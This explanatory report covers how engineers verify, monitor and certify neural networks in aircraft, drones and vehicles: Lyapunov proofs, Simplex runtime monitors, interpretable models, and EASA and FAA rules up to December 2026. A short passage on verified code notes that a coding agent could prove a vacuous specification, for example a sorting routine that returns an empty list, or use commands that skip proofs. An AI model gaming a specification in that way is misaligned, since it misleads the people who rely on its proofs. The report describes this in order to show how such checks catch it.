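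Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time, while a Lyapunov function can prove that a machine settles at its target and stays there. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains a ReLU network to act as the Lyapunov function V. The neurons divide the state space into regions with flat sides, and V is linear in each region. A linear function is lowest at a corner, so the tool only has to check the corners to show that V is positive throughout a region. To show that V falls as the machine moves, the tool combines V's constant slope in each region with bounds on the machine's equations of motion. It uses the exact nonlinear equations, whereas some earlier tools used linear approximations.

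If a region fails either check, the tool returns a state where V fails, and the training program uses that state to improve V. In one two-dimensional example, a candidate V with eight neurons had 16 regions, and ten failed. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a V of this kind is co-NP-complete, so the worst cases will probably remain slow to check.

The closed-loop problems in the 2026 competition were small. One benchmark had control tasks with two to six state dimensions and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and three tools solved all 12 questions. Another, about a drone that moves in only two dimensions, had six state dimensions and 275 parameters, and two tools solved all 80 questions. The drone benchmark used a small neural network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

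The network that flew the winning drone in the Abu Dhabi race has 192 neurons, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, so its size isn't the main obstacle to a proof. But a real drone has at least twelve state dimensions, for its position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates. Engineers would also need trustworthy equations for the air, the motors and the errors in the drone's position estimate. A proof that assumed a perfect position estimate would not have covered the crashes after the accelerometer exceeded its limit.

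Like a stability margin, a closed-loop proof is useful only if the real machine stays within the errors that the engineers allowed for. It also applies only to the range of inputs it covers. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier proofs of collision avoidance for simplified, open-source systems inspired by ACAS X prototypes. In the horizontal version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so a proof about that version doesn't apply at any other speed.

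### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians

Engineers can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as limits on a distance and an angle, but they have no such formula over pixel values for a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take one image x and prove that the network gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies

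|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

In the transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, or one level on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. A pedestrian who steps to the left changes many pixels by far more than that. The proof applies only to images near x, and it doesn't make the network more accurate. The two transformers correctly classify only 60% and 62% of ordinary test images.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce the accuracy that makes learned models attractive. For another benchmark, Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers for small photographs that developers trained to withstand changes of a given size. A network trained for changes of two brightness steps classified 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, and a tool could prove its answer correct and robust for 66%. For a network trained for changes of eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

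Some researchers have tried to make the changes more realistic. One benchmark covers small camera movements, such as a shift of 0.01 mm. The winner proved that 93 of 100 classifications stay the same and found violations in six. However, the benchmark lets each pixel vary separately within its range, so some violations may not match any real movement.

Engineers can also attach an image generator to the network they want to verify. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle that far ahead. A verification tool can then check whether the second network's estimate is close to that distance. This comes much closer to proving that the answer is right. One tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 questions, proving 8 and finding violations in 12. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can draw, so they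 don't apply to a wet camera if the generator never draws water on the lens.

### When a trusted reference exists

These limits matter less if engineers already have a function they trust. For ACAS Xu, that function is the lookup table, and engineers can check a network's advice against it by proof or exhaustive comparison. For the altitude tool, they could try to prove that the network stays within a small tolerance of the performance model at every permitted weight, temperature and wind. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a robustness proof, because it would show that the network's answers are close to the right ones.

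However, the most valuable uses of learning, such as detecting pedestrians, have no such reference.

Control is a partial exception. Engineers can specify that "the drone stays within 1 m of the mark" without knowing the best motor command, so they can try to prove this even for a network that flies better than any controller they could design. So far, they have proved such properties only for machines much simpler than a racing drone.

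## Can engineers check the output instead of the model?

Engineers don't have to prove anything about a network if they can catch its bad outputs before they do harm. Biologists do this when they test predicted protein structures in the laboratory. On a moving machine, the check has to run on board, and a safe fallback has to take over when an output fails.

### A simple backup for a complicated controller

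The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to a 1998 paper on control systems. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. Engineers have verified that a second, much simpler controller can bring the machine to safety from a certain range of states. When the machine nears the edge of that range, the monitor switches control to the backup.

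US Air Force F-16s carry a system of this kind, according to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The pilot takes the place of the complicated controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back once it is heading clear of the terrain.

A bus on a straight road is enough to show the calculation. Suppose a neural network drives it at v = 20 m/s, and the backup does nothing except brake at b = 5 m/s². The bus can stop in v²/2b = 40 m, so it might seem that the monitor can wait until an obstacle is 40 m away. But the sensors, monitor and brakes take time to respond, say τ = 0.5 seconds in total, and the network might be accelerating at up to a = 2 m/s² during that time. The monitor therefore has to switch when the distance to the obstacle falls to

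d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b

This comes to 10 + 0.25 + 44.1, or about 54 m. If the monitor waited until 40 m, the bus would hit the obstacle at 12 m/s.

The formula doesn't depend on how the network works, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the safety argument. This is a big advantage over testing, where each new version weakens the old evidence.

The argument depends on the backup performing as the monitor assumes. If rain reduces the braking to 3 m/s² and the monitor still assumes 5, the bus hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, even though the monitor switched when its rule required. For more complicated machines, the monitor often predicts the next state from a mathematical model and switches if that state is unsafe, as *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes. An error in the model can make the monitor switch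 too late.

A safe backup also has to exist, though it doesn't have to do the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this point fundamental to Simplex. A bus can protect its passengers by braking to a halt, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be able to fly. If the learned odometer inside a Kalman filter fails, plain inertial integration can replace it only until the drift becomes too large.

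### The ASTM standard

ASTM, an international standards organisation, turned this idea into a standard for drones, F3269, in 2017. It revised the standard in 2021 and lists that revision as active. The standard offers "run-time assurance" as an alternative to the usual evidence about how a component was designed. It requires a monitor, a switch, a backup and an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor or the backup uses it.

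The designers have to work out in which operating conditions they can show that some backup keeps the aircraft safe, and in which they can show that some monitor detects trouble. The aircraft may use the system only in conditions where they can show both.

The learned component needs no conventional certification evidence of its own, but the parts around it do. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a function requires design assurance level A, the monitor, switch and backup that protect it also need level A. This is feasible because those parts can be short, conventional programs, which engineers already know how to verify.

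ASTM advises designers not to use the architecture to make up for a poorly designed complex function. It also tells them to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the network and the backup.

### When the monitor relies on learned perception

The bus's monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If it gets that distance from the same camera network that steers the bus, it can't protect against the network's worst mistake, which is failing to detect a pedestrian. When that happens, the network reports a clear road, the monitor calculates that there is plenty of room, and the backup never brakes. If the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, adding the monitor doesn't lower that rate.

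One solution is a separate detector that people can analyse. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses a geometric method to find obstacles in LiDAR data. Its designers proved that the method detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b are constants that depend on the sensor and the method's settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be for the guarantee to apply. The detector doesn't identify the obstacle, but the bus only needs to know that something is there.

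The drawback of Perception Simplex is excessive caution. It has no lane information, so it may brake for a parked car in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the monitor use the learned system's lane markings and worked out when this is safe. They classified learned functions by how information flows between each function and the obstacle detector that the monitor checks.

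The monitor must not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector. Suppose a learned filter removes raindrops from the LiDAR data and deletes a pedestrian by mistake. If the monitor also uses the filtered data, both may miss the pedestrian. The monitor may use lane detection under these rules because lane detection neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it.

Researchers tested this in a driving simulator by making the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle. They ran each system ten times in each situation.

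| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The new monitor kept the safety benefit and recovered much of the lost performance, at least in this simple test. The guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move towards the car, the sensors work and the lane markings are correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is already dangerous.

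Their definition of independence may be too loose. A single end-to-end model produces both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. Neither output feeds the other, but glare or a fault in a shared part of the model could corrupt both at once. The monitor might then dismiss a real obstacle as in another lane. In that case, by their own calculation, the new design is somewhat riskier than the old one, though still no riskier than the learned driver alone.

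### How interventions use up the gain

Even a perfect monitor limits how much a machine can benefit from learning. If the verified detector is only guaranteed to find a child-sized obstacle within 30 m, the braking formula limits the bus to about 14 m/s, no matter how well the network drives. In the simulator, the learned driver finished the route beside the obstacle in 10.5 seconds. With the new monitor, it took an average of 15.1 seconds, excluding three runs it didn't finish.

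Frequent switching to the backup can cancel the learned controller's gain. Suppose a learned controller averages 20 m/s, its backup 5 m/s and a conventional controller 16 m/s. If the backup is in charge for a share s of the time, the average speed is 20 − 15s. Once s exceeds about 27%, the conventional controller is faster on average, and it also comes with better evidence. This matters most for machines like the racing drone, because they gain their advantage near the limits, where a cautious monitor intervenes.

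A learned controller has more room to act when the monitor can choose among several verified backups to suit the situation. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) gave a mobile robot such a set of backups, and it stayed safe when they injected faults.

The monitor can also send its findings to the learned system before taking control. When Bansal and colleagues sent the obstacle's location to a planner in a different simulator, in 29 of 39 runs the car changed lanes in time and finished the route instead of making an emergency stop.

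### A table of the network's mistakes

Engineers can check every output before the system enters service if the function has a trusted reference and a limited number of inputs. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They trained small networks to reproduce the correct advice, ran them on every point in the lookup tables, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In the combined system, which they call a safety net, the program checks these stored exceptions first and runs the network only if the situation isn't among them.

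| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Correct without the exceptions | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and exceptions | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system always agrees with the reference on these points. A worse network needs a longer list of exceptions, so training quality affects the system's size but not its correctness. The researchers trained and tested on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake but is reasonable here because the data contain every input the program will use.

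In flight, the program rounds the real situation to the nearest stored point. An aircraft whose true position lies between two points might therefore get different advice than the original system would give, because that system interpolates between them. An earlier safety net by other researchers used formal verification to cover whole regions between the points, but only at one pair of aircraft speeds.

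The memory savings are also less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB needed for a much fuller version of the system. Their own tables are small enough that storing the right advice for every point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in both cases less than the safety nets take. The method might save memory on the full tables, which they estimate would have over a billion points for each part of ACAS Xu, but they haven't shown that it does. The method also needs a trusted reference, so it can't help with pedestrian detection.

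### Guesses that can only waste time

A computer's processor can use a learned model without a backup controller because it checks every prediction exactly. Programs contain many branches, where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready yet. The processor predicts which way the branch will go and continues without waiting. When the result arrives, it keeps the work if the prediction was right and discards it if not.

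Jiménez and Lin proposed making these guesses with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron, in *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons* (2001). It calculates

y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ is 1 if the program took the most recent branch and −1 if it didn't, x₂ records the branch before that, and so on. The processor predicts that the program will take the branch if y is zero or more. After a wrong guess or a narrow decision, it adjusts each weight by one in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. AMD advertised its first Ryzen processors, released in 2017, as using a neural network for branch prediction.

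If one instruction in five is a branch and each wrong guess wastes 20 clock cycles, a predictor that is wrong 5% of the time adds an average of 0.2 cycles per instruction, and one that is wrong 2% of the time adds 0.08. Neither predictor changes the program's answer. The weights keep changing while the processor runs, so the predictor is "learning AI" in the FAA's terms, but nobody needs to certify its predictions.

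Wrong guesses still take time, and a flight computer that delivers the right command too late has failed, so its engineers have to allow for the slowest case, in which the processor guesses badly. Security is a bigger problem. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that make a processor guess wrong and read secret data. The processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory, from which the attacker can work out the secret. For almost two decades after the perceptron proposal, designers had treated wrong guesses as harmless because they had considered only the program's answers.

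### Learning that produces readable code

Engineers can also use a learned model to find a better algorithm, then run the algorithm without the model. *Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that treated programming as a game. Its network added one processor instruction at a time and received a reward for programs that sorted correctly and quickly.

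AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18. The older program calculated the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B was enough. For five numbers, AlphaDev reduced the program from 46 instructions to 42. The new routines became part of a widely used C++ library and made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists, though only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

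People can follow these programs, and a computer can check them completely. If a program only compares and moves numbers, its behavior depends only on their relative order. Five numbers have 541 possible orders, including ties. 541 tests therefore cover every input, so engineers can trust the result without knowing anything about AlphaDev's network.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, applies the same approach to larger programs. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one resulting program had been helping to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres for over a year, and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

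The waste came from "stranded resources", which VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains as machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, while still having another to spare. The white paper on AlphaEvolve gives the whole solution, which fits on one line. If a job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

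−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the highest score is best. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 20 cores and 10 GB free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.8, and scores about −9. The formula favours the first machine because the second would be left with 18 free cores and only 2 GB of memory to go with them.

According to the white paper, Google used AlphaEvolve's code to choose the machines, rather than a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning, because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer reading the formula can see that it would divide by zero if a job's memory request were zero, and can add a line to handle that case. With a network, the engineer would have to find such a case by testing.

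Later results vary in readability. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4% with an algorithm that Google Cloud describes as clear and human-readable. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calling one chip circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next processors. Engineers don't need to find a circuit intuitive if they can verify that its outputs are right, and Google had required such verification for an earlier AlphaEvolve circuit. AlphaEvolve has also improved a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through power grids, but the result is still a neural network, with all the usual difficulties of assurance.

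### Code that comes with a proof

A stronger check is a proof that the program is correct. Lean and Coq are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Proofs about software used to take experts so long that few projects could use them, but AI has greatly reduced the effort required. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent the individual statements that make up such proofs. The agent proved all 318 in one library without help from a human expert, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

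Agents can also write the code. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents searched for a faster version of an existing program and a proof that the two are equivalent. The old program serves as the specification, much as the performance model could for the altitude tool. For *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), people wrote the core of a program that learns simple state machines by asking questions about them. An agent then restructured parts of the code and added proofs that the final state machine is correct and as small as possible. Lean checked everything, but people still had to check that the theorems matched what they meant to prove.

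That remaining task is easy to get wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an agent could prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes automatic checks for such problems, including trivially true conditions and commands that let a program skip its proof.

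Larger projects are harder. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 projects, each with several connected modules, and found in August that the agents still fell short. It also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, and these proofs exposed errors in the benchmark itself. More capable agents may soon finish such projects, but people will still have to make sure that the specification is right.

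### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers often don't need an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she says that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure).

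One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A computer search found a short list of rules that, like COMPAS, is wrong about a third of the time. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

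That high error rate helps explain why the simple rules do so well. When the data leave an outcome very uncertain, many models reach nearly the same accuracy, and Rudin argues that at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin also objects to the common practice of keeping the opaque model and adding a separate explanation of its decisions. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which those are.

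*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program trained on hospital records that learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but doctors couldn't see whether it had learned this rule or others like it, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate curve for each patient characteristic, plus a few for pairs of characteristics. It was as accurate as the opaque models they compared it with, and doctors could find the asthma curve and correct it.

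The argument has limits even for tables. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found in *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* that neural networks usually lost to collections of decision trees. That supports Rudin's doubts about deep networks, but a collection of hundreds of trees is also hard to read. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) reported in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* that a large pretrained network beat the tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Developers therefore need to measure any loss in performance from using a readable model in each application.

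The argument is weakest for raw data such as images, sound and sensor readings, where a single pixel or acceleration means almost nothing by itself. Learned models beat the readable algorithms on many measures in inertial navigation and weather forecasting, which both use this kind of data.

Rudin and others have tried to make image networks readable too. Their network in *This Looks Like That* (2019) identifies a bird by pointing to parts of the photograph that resemble parts of birds in its training images, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But people can't read the part of the network that determines what counts as a resemblance. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, found that noise too faint to see, or ordinary image compression, could make the network match parts that look nothing alike to a person.

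## How has aviation responded?

Aviation regulators will approve neural networks that people can't interpret, but so far only for functions whose failure would have limited effects, and they ask for new kinds of evidence to replace the old. Europe's regulator, EASA, wrote general guidance before it approved any such networks, while the FAA in the United States began with individual products and fitted them into its existing rules.

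### Europe's guidance and its limit on criticality

EASA publishes concept papers describing the objectives it intends to apply before binding rules exist. The first, in 2021, covered systems that assist people. In 2024 EASA extended the guidance to systems that work alongside people. The papers have no legal force by themselves, but by 2023 EASA was applying them to real projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the ordinary rules don't cover.

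EASA classifies a system by how much authority people hand over to it. The 2024 paper had levels 1 to 3, and EASA has since added level 0.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
| 1 | Supplies information or advice | Make every decision and carry out every action |
| 2 | Can choose and carry out actions | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
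| 3 | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitor it from a distance, or take no part |

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which depend on how bad a failure would be. A network that shows the pilot where the runway is in thick fog would be at level 1, because it only gives information. A wrong answer could still destroy the aircraft, since the pilot could not check it. EASA therefore uses both scales to decide how much evidence an applicant must supply. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

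Under the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept a learned component only if none of its parts needs level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. EASA's reasons are that there is little experience of learned components in service, and that nobody yet has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, EASA will accept only level D.

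Designers can't avoid the limit by splitting the learned component into parts. In a conventional system, engineers can sometimes develop one part to a lower assurance level because a second, independent part protects against its failures. EASA doesn't allow this for parts inside a learned component.

### Learning assurance, objective by objective

EASA replaces the lost evidence with what it calls learning assurance. This covers all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, perform well on new inputs and withstand disturbances. EASA and the company Daedalean developed the approach in a joint report on neural networks.

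Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small pieces to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. In the first V, developers write requirements for the learned component, collect data, train the model and verify it on their own computers. In the second, they install the frozen model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.

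Bezzecchi and colleagues go through EASA's main objectives by number. Two of them, DM-07 and DM-08, require developers to state how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, then check that the data meet those requirements. For the altitude tool, developers could divide weight, temperature and wind into ten ranges each, which gives 1,000 combinations. A set of 300,000 training cases would average 300 per combination, and a reviewer could see at once if any combination had none.

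The same count is impossible for a camera, because a small image of 10,000 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations even if each pixel is only light or dark. Developers instead have to describe the images by a few factors, such as weather, time of day and type of runway, and they can't be sure they have thought of every factor that matters.

Data also have to be representative, which can conflict with completeness. To cover extremely hot days, the altitude tool's developers need many examples of them, but a northern airline rarely flies in such heat. They could train on a set that covers every condition well and estimate the failure rate on a second set that matches the airline's real flights.

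Objectives LM-02 and LM-05 require applicants to choose performance measures and test the model on independent data. LM-04 also requires them to supply a generalisation bound. A fresh test set gives a simple bound, but EASA largely leaves the choice of method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting such objectives. Applicants therefore can't know in advance whether EASA will accept a particular bound.

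Robustness concerns small disturbances and abnormal conditions. If a temperature sensor's reading fluctuates by a tenth of a degree, for example, the altitude tool shouldn't give a bad recommendation. Developers would do better to write this requirement as a limit on the extra fuel burned than on the change in altitude, because when two altitudes burn almost the same amount of fuel, a tiny change in temperature can properly switch the recommendation from one to the other.

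LM-06 covers moving a trained model from the training computer to the aircraft, where memory is scarce and developers often store each weight with fewer digits. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1, and the aircraft's computer stores each one in 8 bits. The values it can store are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.004. For a neuron that adds up 100 inputs of size 1, the rounding errors typically change the total by about 0.02, but by up to 0.4 if they all have the same sign. Developers must document every such conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model. If they later change the onboard computer, they must work out which objectives they need to meet again.

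EASA also asks for explanations of the model's outputs and for data recording in service, which conventional software rarely needs. Engineers and accident investigators must be able to get a detailed technical explanation, while pilots need a simpler one in time to act on it. The recorded data must allow the applicant to monitor the system's safety and investigators to reconstruct what happened.

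Even so, EASA concedes that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. Its guidance includes a separate step for reducing the remaining risk.

### How the FAA accepted a cruise-level network

The FAA started later, holding technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and publishing its roadmap in 2024. In the roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing safety processes unless those are clearly inadequate, and to start with narrow, less critical functions. It also favours gaining early experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights, where fewer people are at risk.

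When a product raises a question that the rules don't answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records how the applicant will show compliance in that case. The best-known example for machine learning concerns Recommended Cruise Level, Collins Aerospace's altitude tool. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe how the company obtained the issue paper.

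For a trial, Collins chose this function, in which a compact network replaces a heavier computation. The function only suggests an altitude and the pilot always decides, so it is rated at level D. The low risk to flights let both sides concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. It also explained where the training data came from, how the company had selected them, and which tools and settings it had used in training. The paper included test results to show that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

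The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, it had to meet the same safety benchmarks as conventional software at its level.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms if applicants supply strong enough data and analysis. That seems right for functions like that of the cruise-level network. But several features made this network unusually easy to accept, and flight-critical functions often lack them.

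The most important factor is that the Collins network is level D software. Engineers already treat such software as a black box, as Cofer notes, so the FAA didn't have to find a substitute for reviewing the detailed design or measuring structural coverage. At level A it would need substitutes for both, and the Collins case provides neither. The older algorithm also serves as a trusted reference for the network, whereas a network that finds runways in camera images has no such reference. And a wrong cruise level wastes only some fuel, while a wrong command during landing could cause a crash within seconds.

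An issue paper also helps other companies less than a general standard would, because it settles only one applicant's case and others can't plan around an agreement whose details they don't know. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI.

### The first European approval

EASA expected to approve its first learned systems by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the reporter Dubois predicted that the first would warn pilots about running off the end of the runway and the next would detect other aircraft.

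The first seems to have arrived about half a year late. In July 2026 EASA approved a runway alerting system for Embraer's E2 airliners, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation (2026), in *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe*, and AIN (2026), in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*. Neither report mentions neural networks, but the Brazilian regulator, ANAC, had announced in December 2025 that the system contains them, and had written a special condition on AI in aircraft to certify it.

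The system recalculates throughout the final approach whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway, based on its speed, weight, flap position and braking ability, and the state of the runway. The braking formula for the bus gives a stopping distance of about 1,200 m for an airliner that touches down at 70 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². If a slippery runway limits braking to 1.2 m/s², the distance is about 2,000 m. If only 1,800 m remain, the pilots should abandon the landing in the second case, and a warning before touchdown lets them do so.

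Embraer, like Collins, used networks because they calculate quickly and need little memory. The weights in Embraer's networks are frozen, and the system can only warn the pilots. A missed warning mostly leaves the crew no worse off than without the system, unless they have come to rely on it. A false warning could make them abandon a safe landing, which takes time and fuel and adds some risk.

This is a more serious job than recommending a cruise altitude, but like the Collins case, it is limited as evidence. Stopping distance follows from known physics, so engineers can probably check the networks against a conventional calculation. The traffic detectors that Dubois expected next would be a harder test if they have to recognise aircraft in camera images, because nobody can write a formula for that task.

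### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Europe is now developing binding rules. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, and Article 108 brings them into aviation law. On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, to put those requirements into practice for levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

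The proposal keeps the cautious approach of the concept papers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it limits how critical an AI system may be at first and rules out systems that keep learning in safety-related use. That would exclude the inertial navigator that keeps training itself while its cameras work.

In June 2026 EASA also released a draft third concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (the method behind the racing drones) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge.

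The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to set out how developers should do the work. Its first issue will cover only supervised learning with frozen weights, up to level C, and will leave out information security and human factors. The committee, in which the regulators took part, couldn't agree on guidance for levels A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA in August 2025 that the committee had about 1,800 comments to address when the first ballot closed in April.

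Most of this work has fallen behind schedule. The earlier targets below come from that briefing and from Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, which reported EASA's original timetable.

| Step | Earlier target | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance on level 3 | 2024 | Draft published in June 2026 |
| First European approval | 2025 | Embraer's runway alert, July 2026 |
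| Final EASA rules for levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | First proposal awaiting EASA's replies to comments in September 2026; second proposal still to come |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | June 2026 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| Worked examples for the standard | Mid-2026 | Draft, due 30 June 2027 |

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* gives the status of the two EASA proposals, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's own page, gives the new dates for the standard. The committee is due to meet again on 7 December, just over three weeks before the deadline. EASA had worried that the standard wouldn't be ready in time to support its rules. If the standard is delayed again, applicants could have binding objectives before they have an agreed way to meet them.

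### The process or the finished model

The FAA has a more basic objection to the draft standard. It thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they end up with. In its meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements and to supply evidence that the deployed system meets each one. For the altitude tool, the requirements might look like this:

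| Characteristic | Possible requirement for the altitude tool |
|---|---|
| Precision | Matches the performance model's choice in 99% of the recorded cases |
| Behaviour | Never recommends an altitude above the ceiling, and gives no advice outside the permitted weights and temperatures |
| Expected error | Costs at most 0.2% more fuel than the best altitude, on average, over new flights |
| Level of confidence | Tests support the fuel figure with 95% confidence |
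| Sensitivity | A temperature error of 1°C never costs more than another 0.5% in fuel |
| Data completeness | The data include every permitted combination of weight, temperature and wind ranges |

There is a good argument for the FAA's position. Regulators trust the process for conventional software largely because it has worked for decades, and learned models have no such record. A good process can also produce a bad network. Training the same design twice from different random starting weights gives two different functions with almost identical paperwork, and only evaluating the finished networks can show which is better.

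The FAA had already sponsored work on judging products more directly. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes the result, three "overarching properties" called intent, correctness and innocuity. Roughly, the designers must have defined the right behaviour, the product must behave that way, and anything extra in it must do no harm. The third is hard to apply to a neural network because nobody can identify the extra parts. The report that presents these properties is not official guidance.

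Testing alone can't provide enough confidence in the most critical functions, so some of it has to come from evidence about how people built the system. The committee argues that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the effort required rises with the severity of a failure. It also describes its approach as performance-based, with engineers setting requirements for the whole system.

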